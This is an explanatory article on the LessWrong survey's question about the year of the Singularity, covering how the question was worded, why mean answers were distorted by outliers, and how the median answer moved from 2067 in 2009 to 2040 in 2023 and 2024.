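# The LessWrong survey's "year of the Singularity" question: wording, results and changes since 2009

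## The survey and what its Singularity question asks

LessWrong is an online forum about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, among others. In 2009 the blogger Scott Alexander, a regular on the forum who posted as Yvain, surveyed its readers. He asked about their age, politics, religion and IQ, and how likely they thought it was that, for example, there are aliens in the galaxy or a cryonically frozen person will be revived. He also asked for the year of the Singularity, loosely the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world. The question appeared again in later surveys, so the answers record how readers' expectations changed.

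The first survey, in May 2009, drew 166 people. Yvain ran the second two years later, after seeing a commenter cite the 2009 survey as "the most recent survey I know of". *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports 1,090 respondents. Yvain then ran a survey every year through 2014, each with between about 1,200 and 1,600 responses. In 2016 a user called Elo announced the survey, and a small team called FortForecast built and hosted it. Its stated aim was to reach the "diaspora", readers who had drifted away to other blogs, Tumblr and chat channels. Another survey followed in 2017, and then the tradition lapsed for some years. The user Screwtape revived it, and *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) mixed questions from the old surveys with new ones. Despite the word "Unofficial", Screwtape's position was not known to differ from that of earlier organisers. Screwtape did not work for LessWrong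 and, as far as Screwtape knew, no earlier organiser had either.

The surveys are all voluntary and open to anyone who feels like a member. Screwtape's invitation included people who only read the site and those who hardly read it but followed related blogs. Even in 2011, when the site was busy, 165 respondents reported zero karma (points for posts and comments that others liked) and another 406 skipped the karma question, so Yvain could show only that 519 of the 1,090 posted on LessWrong at all. The answers therefore describe interested readers, few of whom work on AI. The home page of the series, *The LessWrong Community Census*, lists giving members some data to argue over and practise on as the survey's first purpose and learning about the users as its second; nobody set it up to make forecasts.

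### What "Singularity" meant to these readers

The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity* entry lists several meanings of the term, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. It sorts them into three schools, following an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up its own progress along smooth curves, so one can predict dates from them (Kurzweil's date for the Singularity is 2045). The Event Horizon school, which goes back to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who coined the word, holds that we can no longer foresee what happens once minds smarter than ours exist. The Intelligence Explosion school starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a mind able to improve its own design becomes better at improving it, which sets off a feedback loop. According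 to the wiki, people on LessWrong mostly use the term in this last sense. That fits the 2009 survey, in which 85 of the 114 people with a view preferred Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity to Hanson's, where the whole economy shifts to a faster rate of growth without any single runaway machine. The opening definition had not changed by February 2021, when a user last edited LessWrong's *Singularity* page.

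Even respondents who favour the same school could date different events. An intelligence explosion might begin when a machine first matches a human researcher, when it starts to redesign itself, or when the effects become obvious to everybody. Someone who expects a slow process could put decades between the first of these and the last. The question's wording in 2011 and 2016 did not specify which to date. One respondent to the 2011 survey asked whether human-level AI was the moment that counted, since the whole process seemed more gradual than that. Another thought the word "Singularity" nearly meaningless, because every definition came down to a horizon beyond which nobody can see, and a horizon recedes as one approaches it. While Yvain was drafting the 2012 survey, a reader asked for a separate question about the first human-level artificial general intelligence because the Singularity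 was hard to define.

In 2016, one respondent reported leaving everything about Singularities blank because the term was not "well-defined enough" to discuss coherently, even for someone willing to grant intelligence explosions. If pressed for a view, this person would have been "a coin flip". Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about people who mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste", and using the word in a survey without defining it encourages the same confusion. The objection seems right about any single answer, because two people with identical expectations about AI can enter quite different years, and the survey can't show that they differ only in how they define the word.

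### The 2011 wording and its two readings

The question was also ambiguous about how likely the Singularity should be by the year given. Yvain's summary of the 2009 results describes the question only as asking for a year in which the Singularity "might take place". *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey* (Yvain, 2011) worded it more carefully, asking for a year with "an even chance of the Singularity falling before or after that year", and added: "If you don't think a Singularity will ever happen, leave blank."

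The wording leaves open how to treat the chance that a Singularity never happens. A respondent who thinks there is a two-in-three chance of one ever occurring could count the remaining third as "after that year" or set it aside.

Some notation helps. Let q be the chance that a Singularity ever happens. Let G(y) be the chance that it has come by year y, given that it happens at some point. On the first reading the respondent assumes that the event occurs and splits the possible dates in half. The answer is the conditional median year, the y that solves

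G(y) = 0.5

On the second reading "never" counts as a way of not having happened by year y. The answer is the unconditional median year, the y that solves

q × G(y) = 0.5

For a hypothetical respondent, G reaches 25% in 2050, 50% in 2080 and 75% in 2150. The conditional answer is 2080 whatever q is, but the unconditional answer depends heavily on q. If q is 2/3, the overall chance by 2080 is only 2/3 × 50%, or about 33%. It reaches 50% when G reaches 75%, in 2150, so the same beliefs give an unconditional answer 70 years later than the conditional one.

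Rearranging the second equation gives G(y) = 1/(2q), so the unconditional answer is always further along the same curve. The table lists this answer for several values of q, calculated by linear interpolation between the invented respondent's three dates.

| Chance q that it ever happens | G(y) must reach | Unconditional answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2080 |
| 90% | 56% | about 2096 |
| 80% | 62.5% | 2115 |
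| 67% | 75% | 2150 |
| 60% | 83% | some time after 2150 |
| below 50% | more than 100% | none |

In the last row, a respondent who puts q below one half has no unconditional median year, because G cannot exceed 100%. If q is just above one half, the median year exists but can be extremely far in the future. A commenter in 2011 pointed out that a single person at 50.01% who answered this way could badly distort the average, and hoped that Yvain would report more than the mean.

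Respondents interpreted the question both ways. In the comments on Yvain's announcement, one had answered unconditionally but conceded that the question's first sentence, read literally, suggested the conditional reading. A reply described the same method: "Keep adding years until the cumulative probability is 50%". This eventually gave a year, though a much later one than the conditional reading would have given. Another respondent had answered conditionally and defended the choice with the example of a person who gives a Singularity about a 0.03% chance a year for the next thousand years, with the rate halving every thousand years after that, for a total of roughly 52%. Half of that total falls before the year 3011, which is the conditional answer. The unconditional answer is around the year 7000, although this person thinks that a Singularity, if one comes, is as likely before 3011 as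 after.

The literal reading has the better of the textual argument, I think most readers would grant, because of the instruction about blanks.

Under the conditional reading, only people who rule out a Singularity entirely have no year to give, and the instruction told them to leave the box blank. Under the unconditional reading, anyone who puts the probability of a Singularity below 50% also has no year to give, and the instruction did not mention them. One such respondent felt that a blank would "convey a great deal more certainty" than the belief behind it, and typed an explanation into the box. Another left the box blank because their probability was below 50%. A third thought human extinction would more likely than not come first, and could not see how to answer. Nobody counted how many people used each reading, so the answers from these early surveys mix the two in unknown proportions.

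### The conditional wording and the blank box

Yvain disliked changing old questions because changes break the comparison with earlier years, but he made an exception for the Singularity question. When he posted a draft of the 2012 survey, a reader called the question unclear and proposed an unconditional version. Respondents would give the year by which they thought the Singularity had a 50% chance of happening, with the other 50% covering "later or not at all", and would answer "never" if they put the total chance below one half. Yvain promised a fix, but he made the question conditional instead. The new version asked for the median year assuming the Singularity happens at all, which a reader later wrote as the year at which P(before | ever) and P(after | ever) both equal 0.5.

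The 2016 organisers built on Yvain's 2014 questionnaire. They asked respondents for a year such that, "conditional on the Singularity occurring, there is an even chance" of it happening before or after that year. They asked anyone who found a Singularity "so unlikely you don't even want to condition on it" to leave the question blank.

The conditional version is probably better for a survey of this kind. Everyone with a q above zero can answer it, including the person who expected extinction first, and a fall in q from 60% to 51% no longer moves an answer by centuries. If a respondent's beliefs stay the same, switching from the unconditional reading to the conditional one can only make their year earlier or leave it unchanged. The new wording also allows answers from sceptics who previously had no year to give, and their conditional dates could be early or late.

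However, the answer carries no information about q. A respondent who is 95% sure of a Singularity and one who gives it 10% can both write 2080. The 2012, 2014 and 2016 surveys included probability questions on a dozen or so other subjects, from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to global warming, but none on the Singularity. Without one, nobody can convert the conditional years into unconditional ones. The conditional median could therefore be 2080 even if most readers expect no Singularity by then, or ever.

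Conditioning on a Singularity occurring can also make the answer earlier. If a respondent thinks each decade brings some risk of a catastrophe that would rule out a Singularity, the futures in which one occurs are disproportionately those in which it occurs soon. Someone who is more pessimistic about survival may therefore give an earlier year.

Blank answers are a poor guide to scepticism because respondents left the question blank for different reasons. In 2011 a blank officially meant "never", and one respondent who felt unqualified to answer entered a year anyway to avoid being taken for a disbeliever. In 2016 it meant "too unlikely to condition on", and respondents decided for themselves how unlikely that was. The person who objected to the term itself also left a blank. Tired respondents presumably did too, since the 2016 organisers had found in the 2014 data that people skipped more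 questions towards the end of the form, and skipped tricky ones anywhere. Writing about a neighbouring question, on when automation would leave most people struggling to find work, the 2016 analyst acknowledged that a blank meaning "never" looked the same as a blank from someone who had not seen the question. One respondent that year suggested having people enter −1 or 0 for a very unlikely Singularity, which would have distinguished sceptics from people who skipped the question but added more impossible years to the data.

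## How the raw answers are turned into one year

Respondents could type anything into the answer box, and some entered a year in the past or a long row of 9s. A reader who worked from the raw data had to throw out values such as 30, 1800 and 2147483647, the largest number that a standard 32-bit integer can hold. Someone commenting on Yvain's *2012 survey results* concluded that free-response text fields "are the devil". The organisers have tried using the mean and the median to reduce these answers to one year, but only the median has worked.

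### Why one answer can ruin the mean

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, so each answer pulls on it in proportion to its distance from the rest. If N people answer, and one of them enters x while the others average m, the mean is

m + (x − m)/N

If 1,200 answers average 2100, adding a single answer of 100,000 raises the mean by about 82 years, and adding one of one billion raises it by more than 800,000 years. The median depends only on the order of the answers, so a joke answer of one billion moves the midpoint of the sorted list by half a place, just as a sincere answer of 2200 does.

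The mean can work well on other questions. In the 2009 survey, reported in Yvain's *survey results*, respondents also guessed when Thomas Edison patented the lightbulb. Yvain gave the correct year as 1880. The mean guess was 1879.3 and the median was 1880. One person had entered 2172, but another had entered 1700, and the two errors largely cancelled. Far-off answers about the Singularity don't cancel, because a sincere answer can be any number of years after the median but can't be earlier than the year of the survey, which is only some decades before the median.

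### What the published means imply

The published means are 9,899 AD in 2009, about 167 billion (1.67 × 10^11) in 2013, 2143 in 2014 and about 81 quadrillion (8.1 × 10^16) in 2016. A few people's answers were enough to produce the largest of these. In *2011 Survey Results*, Yvain called the mean "useless" because some people had entered very high numbers, and reported only the median and quartiles.

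The 2016 analyst "didn't bother to filter out the silly answers" but published the sum of all the answers, which was just over 10^20. Dividing the sum by the mean gives 1,233 answers. A single entry of 10^20 accounts for the whole mean, since 10^20 / 1,233 is 8.11 × 10^16. It also accounts for the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their mean. When one answer M is far larger than all the others, the standard deviation of N answers is almost exactly M/√N. Here that is 10^20 / √1,233, or 2.848 × 10^18, which matches the published figure.

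Without that entry, the mean would still be 4.8 million, because the other 1,232 answers add up to about 5.9 billion. If they were all ordinary years around 2100, they would add up to only 2.6 million, so at least one more respondent must have entered a year in the millions or later.

In 2013, two huge answers probably inflated the mean. Multiplying the mean by the 1,195 answers gives a sum of about 2 × 10^14. A single entry of that size would have produced a standard deviation of 5.8 × 10^12, but Yvain reported 4.09 × 10^12. Two entries of 10^14 each match both the mean and the standard deviation. Yvain complained that year about people who had filled the whole answer field with 9s, and fourteen 9s make a number just under 10^14.

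Yvain then removed every answer that was in the past or had more than four digits. The mean fell from 167 billion to 2150, while the median moved from 2090 to 2089. Even the filtered mean is a poor guide to a typical answer, because about three in four respondents who gave a year answered 2150 or earlier.

Yvain wrote in *2014 Survey Results* that the mean was "almost entirely dependent on which stupid responses we choose to delete as outliers", whereas the median hardly ever changed. No deletion rule is stated for the 2014 mean of 2143. The remaining answers had a standard deviation of 357 years, compared with 226 in the filtered 2013 data. A single answer of 9999, which the four-digit rule would allow, raises the mean of a survey this size by nearly seven years. That is as large as the difference between the 2013 and 2014 means, so the difference is not good evidence of a change of opinion.

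### The puzzle of the 2009 mean

Yvain attributed the 2009 mean of 9,899 to one person who "insisted on putting 100,000 AD". That entry cannot fully explain the mean unless very few people answered. If all 166 respondents gave a year and the other 165 averaged 2100, the entry would raise the mean to only about 2,700. With the same average for the other answers, the mean would reach 9,899 only if about 13 people answered. If all 166 answered, removing the entry would still leave a mean above 9,300.

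A single answer of 1,000,000 would explain the mean. If there were 128 answers and the rest averaged 2100, the mean would be almost exactly 9,899. Yvain did not report how many people gave a year, but 128 is plausible, since several opinion questions on the same form drew between 102 and 146 usable answers. About ten answers of 100,000 would also fit, though it seems less likely that ten people would choose the same extreme year. The spreadsheet Yvain released may not show which explanation is right, because it omits twelve people who wanted to remain private, and any of them could have given the extreme answer. The median that year was 2067, which is reliable under either explanation.

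### Other statistics with the same weakness

In 2011 Yvain worried that an earlier question mentioning the year 2100 had influenced the answers, so Yvain changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and ran a t-test on the answers before and after the change. The difference was not significant. But a t-test judges the difference between two means against the spread of the answers. If the very high numbers were still in the data, the test could hardly have detected a shift of ten or twenty years, and the result is only weak evidence that the earlier question had no effect.

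A few extreme answers can also distort correlations. In the 2012 data, a reader noticed that taller people seemed to give lower guesses for the height of the tallest redwood tree, with a correlation of about −0.2. Another reader traced the whole effect to one respondent, who claimed to be 13 centimetres tall and put the redwood at 10,000 feet. In the cleaned data the correlation was −0.02. *2014 Survey Results* reports a correlation of 0.131 between the Singularity year and belief in supernatural events, which calls for similar caution because a few believers with very late dates could produce a figure of that size.

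### What filtering does to the median

Deleting outliers changes the median only slightly. Removing the k latest answers moves the midpoint k/2 places earlier in the sorted list. In 2013 about 300 answers lay between the lower quartile, 2060, and the median, 2090, or roughly ten per year. Removing twenty very late answers would therefore move the median by about one year, which is the change Yvain found.

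Somewhat more bad answers than that would not do much harm. Scott Alexander's "Lizardman's Constant Is 4%" (2013) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that 4% of poll respondents give absurd answers through mischief or error. In the 2013 survey, that would be 48 people. If all of them had entered absurdly late years, they would have made the median only two or three years later. In practice, people favour round numbers (the most common answer in 2016 was 2100), so the median can stay on a popular year while many answers change and then jump several years at once.

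Organisers may not need to delete answers that give very late years. A respondent who reads the question unconditionally may sincerely need a five-digit year, and another may type a row of 9s to mean "not for a very long time". The median counts both as later than the middle, which is probably what the respondents meant, and deleting them makes the community look slightly less sceptical than it is. The case for deleting past years such as 1800 is stronger, because they make no sense under any reading of the question.

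### People who gave no year

The median covers only the people who gave a year. In 2013 that was 1,195 of 1,636 respondents, and in 2014 it was 1,177 of 1,503, though the 2014 count probably excludes a few people whose answers Yvain had deleted. The share appears to have been much lower in 2016, at 40% of the 3,083 responses reported in a list of turnouts under *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey*.

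Most of the people who gave no year in 2016 also skipped many other questions. Only about 1,600 people answered the first probability question, which asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads. The question just before the Singularity year, on whether cryonics works in principle, got 1,628 answers, and the one just after it, on genetically modifying one's children, got 1,618. So about 1,620 people were still filling in the form at that point, and roughly three quarters of them gave a year.

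Another way to allow for people who gave up is to compare the number of answers to the year question with the number of answers to a question that appeared in all three surveys. That question was about the chance that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people.

| Survey | Respondents | Gave a year | Share of respondents | Answered the catastrophe question | Year answers per 100 catastrophe answers |
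|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,636 | 1,195 | 73% | 1,502 | 80 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,177 | 78% | 1,394 | 84 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 1,233 | 40% | 1,455 | 85 |

By this measure willingness to name a year barely changed between 2014 and 2016, despite the drop in the raw share.

The missing answers could still change the median. In 2013, 441 people gave no year. If they had all entered very late years, the median would have been around 2134 instead of 2090, and if they had all entered very early ones, around 2068. Both figures assume that answers are spread evenly between the quartiles. The true median is surely well inside that range, since people who skip a question for lack of time needn't have unusual views about it. But the instruction about blanks gave sceptics an extra reason to skip it, and their years could well differ from everyone else's.

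Readers of the 2012 results tried to find out what kind of person leaves questions blank. One found essentially no correlation, among 423 people, between the number of questions they skipped and their conscientiousness score on a personality test. This is a little reassuring, although the comparison left out anyone who hadn't reported a personality score. Another reader worried that people with low IQs were leaving the IQ question blank, but someone replied that college admission test scores didn't differ significantly between people who reported an IQ and people who didn't. The same method would work for the Singularity year, by comparing people who gave a year with people who didn't on questions that both groups answered, such as the chance of a catastrophe.

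### Gwern's data files

Anyone who wants to try this can start from the individual answers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern hosts data files for the 2009, 2011, 2012, 2013 and 2014 surveys at gwern.net. The 2012 file matters most here because Yvain's write-up that year left out the answers to the Singularity question.

A median recalculated from public data may not match a published one exactly. Respondents could keep their answers private, and one reader's tally of the public 2012 data covered 1,067 of 1,195 responses. Another reader found four rows in that data that duplicated the row above. Some blank answers in the 2012 file also contained a space, which led the statistics program R to treat a column of numbers as text labels and to number the labels 1, 2, 3 and so on. Carelessly converting the column back to numbers returned those label numbers instead of the original values. A reader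 ran into this with the IQ scores, and a column of years with the same kind of blanks would have the same problem.

Gwern's own analyses dealt with other subjects. The *‘survey’ directory* on gwern.net lists "LessWrong and Cryonics" (2013), "LWer Effective Altruism Donations, 2013–2014" (2015) and a chart of donations against age, but no title that concerns the Singularity year. Gwern also had a reputation as a statistician in the comments on the survey posts. After publishing the 2012 results, Yvain asked whether somebody, preferably a person who knew the standard criticisms of such studies, could check if LessWrong readers were disproportionately first-born, and added, "Or Gwern? I would trust Gwern on this."

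## What respondents answered, from 2009 to the latest survey

The median Singularity year moved later over the first few surveys and was about 2090 in 2013 and 2014. By 2022 it had fallen to the early 2040s, where it remained in 2023 and 2024.

In the table, "years ahead" is the median minus the year of the survey. If nobody changed their mind, the median would stay the same and "years ahead" would fall by one each year.

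| Survey | Respondents | Gave a year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | not reported | not reported | 2067 | not reported | 58 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | not reported | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 | 69 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | – | – | – | 2150 | – |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 1,195 | 2060 | 2089 | 2150 | 76 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,177 | 2060 | 2090 | 2150 | 76 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 1,233 | after 2042 | 2080 | 2150 | 64 |
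| 2017 | about 300 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 61 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 186 | 135 | 2035 | 2043 | 2060 | 21 |
| 2023 | 558 | 397 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | 17 |
| 2024 | 279 | 201 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 16 |

A dash marks a gap in the series. The 2012 results post omitted the question, so the upper quartile for that year comes from Screwtape, who checked the old data files after the 2023 survey. Screwtape found that the upper quartile was 2150 in five surveys in a row, from 2011 to 2016, and that the lower quartile in 2016 was later than the median in 2022. This second comparison can't show whether the median fell gradually or all at once, because it has no data between 2016 and 2022, a gap Screwtape called a "blind spot".

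The medians for 2013 and 2022 are calculated from filtered responses. Without the filter, the 2022 median would be 2042.5. In 2023 and 2024, Screwtape's filters changed neither the median nor the quartiles.

The years-ahead figures are also slightly rough because they ignore the month of the survey. Yvain ran the first survey in May, while Screwtape posted the 2023 form on 2 December, according to LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of survey posts. Counting in months would lower the 2023 figure from 17 years to about 16.

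### The rise from 2009 to 2014

Between 2009 and 2011 the median answer moved from 2067 to 2080, and in *2011 Survey Results* Yvain remarked that the Singularity had "gotten later". Most of the survey's probability answers, however, were within one or two percent of the 2009 results, even though the sample was more than six times as large. Yvain took this as a sign that the survey measured the community's opinion rather than the views of whoever happened to respond.

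The 13-year rise could still be chance, because the first survey was so small. A 95% interval for the median of n answers extends roughly √n places on either side of the middle of the sorted list. If, in 2009, 128 people gave a year, which is one number that would explain that year's strange mean, and their answers had the same spread as those of 2011, the interval runs from about 2056 to about 2092, which includes the 2011 median. This interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes a random sample and the respondents were volunteers.

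The evidence is better for the next rise, to 2089 in 2013. The lower quartile moved by a similar amount, from 2050 to 2060, and *2014 Survey Results* reports almost exactly the same figures a year later. Both surveys had more than a thousand answers to the question. The 2013 survey ran for 40 days and the 2012 survey for 23, but 1,506 people answered the 2013 survey in its first 23 days, so the community was probably still growing.

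The median respondent's expected wait for the Singularity grew from 58 years in 2009 to 69 in 2011 and 76 in 2013. Between 2013 and 2014 the median predicted date moved one year later, so the expected wait stayed the same.

The upper quartile stayed at 2150 from 2011 to 2014, meaning that a quarter of respondents gave that year or a later one. Screwtape expected the figure to vary a little, as the lower quartile did, and at first suspected a mistake in the data query, but the old results posts gave the same number. The most likely reason is that 2150 is a popular round answer, which can keep a quartile from changing just as it can the median.

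### A small change in 2016

The median answer in 2016 was 2080, ten years earlier than in 2014. This put the Singularity 64 years away, compared with 76 in the 2014 survey. The analyst who published the results nevertheless wrote that the median "doesn't seem to have changed much".

That was a reasonable view, since the median can shift from one round year to another even when very few people change their answers. One or two respondents in a hundred may have moved from 2090 or 2100 to 2080, or many more may have. The upper quartile was still 2150, so there was no general shift towards earlier dates.

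### The fall by 2022

*2022 Survey Results* reports a median of 2043, with quartiles of 2035 and 2060. The median was 37 years earlier than in 2016, and the gap between the survey year and the median had shrunk from 64 years to 21. The 2022 median was earlier than the 2016 lower quartile, and the 2022 upper quartile was earlier than the 2016 median.

Screwtape's first comment on seeing the surveys plotted together was "Wait, what?" The wording seemed basically the same every year to Screwtape, apart from the instruction about when to leave the box blank. Yvain had also made the question conditional in 2012, but that was well before the answers fell. Screwtape decided that the fall made "directional sense", because the Singularity might have gone from a problem for one's grandchildren to "something that's going to happen in your lifetime".

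In the 2014 survey, the median age was 26 and the median Singularity year was 2090, when a 26-year-old respondent would turn 102. In the 2023 survey, the median age was 29 and the median Singularity year was 2040, when a 29-year-old respondent would be about 46.

Only 135 people gave a year in 2022, but sampling error can't explain a fall this large. If the answers are spread evenly between the quartiles, the √n rule gives an interval of roughly 2040–2048 for the median. The next two surveys had similar results. In 2023 Screwtape promoted the survey more widely, nearly three times as many people answered the question, and the median was 2040. In 2024 Screwtape publicized it less and turnout halved, but the median was again 2040.

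Respondents were about as likely to name a year as before. In 2022, 73% did so, followed by 71% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, compared with 73% in 2013 and 78% in 2014. So the fall doesn't seem to come from sceptics leaving the question blank, though the kinds of people who skipped it could have changed.

The difference between the 2022 median of 2043 and the later median of 2040 is much less certain, because the intervals overlap heavily, at about 2040 to 2048 for 2022, 2039 to 2044 for 2023 and 2038 to 2046 for 2024. The median stayed at 2040 from 2023 to 2024, so the time from the survey to the median year fell from 17 years to 16 only because a year had passed.

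### How far the whole distribution moved

The change in answers between 2014 and 2022 was not confined to those near the median. In 2014 at least three quarters of the answers were 2060 or later, while in 2022 at least three quarters were 2060 or earlier.

Subtracting the survey year from each quartile shows how the distribution changed.

| Survey | Years to lower quartile | Years to median | Years to upper quartile | Years between quartiles |
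|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 39 | 69 | 139 | 100 |
| 2014 | 46 | 76 | 136 | 90 |
| 2022 | 13 | 21 | 38 | 25 |
| 2023 | 10 | 17 | 37 | 27 |
| 2024 | 8 | 16 | 36 | 28 |

Between 2014 and 2022, the median wait until the predicted Singularity fell from 76 years to 21, the lower quartile from 46 to 13 and the upper quartile from 136 to 38. Each wait shrank to about 28% of its former length, so the later dates moved by far more years than the early ones. The lower quartile moved 25 calendar years earlier, the median 47 and the upper quartile 90. Respondents also agreed much more, at least in calendar years, with the middle half of their answers spanning 25 years instead of 90.

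After 2022, by contrast, the upper quartile stayed at 2060 while the lower quartile moved from 2035 to 2033 and then 2032. This could mean that people who already expected an early Singularity moved their dates slightly earlier while everyone else kept theirs. But with samples this small, the three-year shift may be noise.

Quartiles also don't show the most extreme answers, and some respondents still put the Singularity centuries away. In 2023, 8 of the 391 people who gave a year that wasn't in the past chose 2500 or later. Screwtape saw a cluster of answers at 2500 in the 2024 data as well.

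### Different people in each survey

These results don't show how many individuals changed their minds. Only 25% of respondents in 2022 and 31% in 2023 said they had taken an earlier survey. In 2024, 52% did, about the same as in 2014. Screwtape has kept an ID key on the form, which sometimes makes it possible to compare one person's answers across years. Such a comparison would separate changes of opinion from changes in who took part.

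Committed members have given different answers from casual ones, so the results depend on who takes part. After the 2011 survey, a reader measured attachment to LessWrong by combining karma, time in the community, and how much of the Sequences (Yudkowsky's founding essays) a person had read. The analysis covered 822 people who had answered at least one probability question in percentages. Those with stronger ties were more likely to give a Singularity year and, after the reader limited the effect of outliers, gave earlier years. Both results were significant at the 1% level. The reader didn't report the size of the difference in years, so nobody can use it to correct the medians for a change in membership.

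### Questions about AI and jobs

Two surveys placed a second question about the future of AI near the Singularity question. In 2016, the second question was about automation and jobs. Its median answer was 2050, 30 years earlier than that survey's median for the Singularity. The published sum and mean imply that 1,048 people answered it, fewer than the 1,233 who gave a Singularity year.

In 2023 Screwtape asked when AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The median answer was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035. The question drew 425 answers, slightly more than the 397 for the Singularity question, and 31 of them gave 2023 or an earlier year. When Screwtape removed those 31, the lower quartile rose to 2027 and the median and upper quartile stayed the same. Screwtape conceded, though, that people who thought GPT had already done it "have a point about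 the wording", since the question didn't specify how many tasks, or which ones.

In 2023, the median year given for the Singularity was ten years later than the median for expert-level AI. Anyone who used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of expert-level AI should have given the same year for both. Some may have done so, but the middle halves of the two sets of answers barely overlap, since the upper quartile for expert-level work was 2035 and the lower quartile for the Singularity was 2033. Most respondents evidently had a later or larger event in mind. The typical gap between one person's two answers may not be ten years, because the two medians can come from different people. Measuring that gap would require the individual answers.

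The five questions in the "traditional" section of the 2024 results do not include the question about expert work, so the section has no second result to compare with the stable Singularity median.

### The 2025 census

Screwtape ran another census over the winter of 2025–26 and planned to close it on 8 January 2026. *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025) describes copying the 2024 questions and then making changes, such as dropping those about language models. The draft left room for five questions in the traditional section, which had exactly five in 2024, including the Singularity year, so that question was probably kept. The table stops at 2024, and the 2022–2024 figures are too close together and too noisy to predict the next median.

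## Why the answers moved, and how they compare with other forecasts

The median answer rose by 22 years between 2009 and 2013 and fell by 37 between 2016 and 2022. Respondents may have changed their minds about AI, but the questionnaire could also have influenced their answers, and different people took each survey.

### Anchoring on 2100

People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In 2011 Yvain tested whether an earlier question about global catastrophes, which mentioned 2100, had anchored answers about the Singularity year. Using a t-test, Yvain found no significant difference between the first 104 of the 1,090 responses and those that came after the question order was changed. According to *2011 Survey Results*, the trend was even "in the wrong direction".

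A test of this size can rule out only a very large effect. If about three quarters of each group gave a year, Yvain was comparing roughly 78 answers with 740. Suppose Yvain had first removed the absurd answers, and the rest had a standard deviation of 226 years, as in the filtered 2013 data. The standard error of the difference between the two means is then

226 × √(1/78 + 1/740) ≈ 27 years

A difference has to be at least about 53 years, twice its standard error, to count as significant. Since the trend was in the opposite direction from what anchoring predicts, an anchoring effect of more than 50 years is unlikely. An effect of 13 years, which would explain the whole rise from 2009 to 2011, is still possible. Comparing medians would have been better but still imprecise, because the median of 78 answers with the 2011 spread has a 95% interval from about 2066 to 2112.

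The direction of the trend is also weak evidence. The previous median was 2067, so Yvain presumably expected the mention of 2100 to make answers later, but the people who saw 2100 first gave earlier answers. If the absurd answers were still in the data, the group with the largest one probably had the later mean. Nine in ten respondents were in the other group, so that group probably had the largest absurd answer, and its mean would probably have been later whether or not 2100 influenced the people who saw it first.

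The most common answer in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* was still 2100, which could reflect anchoring or a preference for round numbers. Anchoring can't explain much of the change in the median, because the catastrophe question mentioned 2100 in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016, while the median rose and fell back. By 2022 the median had moved far away from 2100.

### The change of wording

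The median answer was nine years later in 2013 than in 2011, even though the conditional wording that Yvain introduced in 2012 should, if anything, have made answers earlier. The increase might therefore have been larger under the old wording.

The new wording could have contributed to the rise by inviting answers from many of the people who expected no Singularity, whom Yvain had told in 2011 to leave the box blank. If the 2011 answers were spread evenly between the quartiles, about 53% of them were earlier than 2089. Adding enough very late answers to make up 6% of the new total, or about 72 people in 2013, would reduce that share to 50% and move the median to 2089.

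The lower quartile is harder to explain this way. Moving it from 2050 to 2060 by adding late answers would take about 300 people, a quarter of everyone who gave a year in 2013. Fewer would be enough if many answers fell exactly on 2050 and 2060, as they may well have.

The later fall came long after this change, so the wording can't explain it.

### Newcomers and regulars

The median can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people respond to each survey. In 2013, 638 of the 1,636 respondents, or about 40%, said they had taken an earlier survey. Another 784 said they hadn't, and 215 didn't answer.

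Committed members gave earlier years in the 2011 reader analysis, so an influx of newcomers could push the median later. Committed members were also more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest threat to humanity, and less confident that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe. They may have learned to take AI more seriously on LessWrong, or they may have become regulars because they already did.

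Many newcomers joined between 2011 and 2013. The number of respondents who had been around since the Overcoming Bias days barely changed, from 302 to 285, but their share of the sample fell from 28% to 17%. For this to explain the whole nine-year rise, the old-timers would need to have been about 31 percentage points more likely than everyone else to give a year before 2089, for example 76% against 45%.

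That seems too large. In the 2011 analysis, the link between commitment and earlier Singularity years also remained when the reader measured commitment only by karma and reading of the Sequences, without time in the community. By that standard, the 2013 respondents were not obviously less committed, since 26% had read all of the Sequences, compared with 23% who had read almost all of them in 2011. Turnover probably explains only some of the rise.

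Turnover could explain the whole fall in the median by 2022 if most people with later dates stopped responding, because that survey was so small. At most about 308 people gave a year of 2043 or earlier in 2016, and only about 68 did in 2022. But only a quarter of the 2022 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey, so most of those with early dates were probably new to it. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of returning respondents rose from 31% to 52% and the median stayed at 2040.

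### Predicting the Singularity within one's lifetime

Perhaps people expect the Singularity within their lifetimes because they hope to benefit from it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called this tendency the Maes-Garreau law. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the limit at the last date a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime.

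In 2011 a reader objected that the survey results didn't fit the law. The median respondent was 25, and an actuarial table gave a 25-year-old about 52 more years, until 2063. The median Singularity year was 2080, so the typical respondent would be dead by then. Others replied that educated people live longer than average, and that the limit should be the age one might reach, such as 95, instead of the average lifespan. Someone who was 25 in 2011 turns 95 in 2081, a year after the median Singularity date. The 2011 medians fit the law almost perfectly with that limit but not with the average lifespan, so they can't show which side was right.

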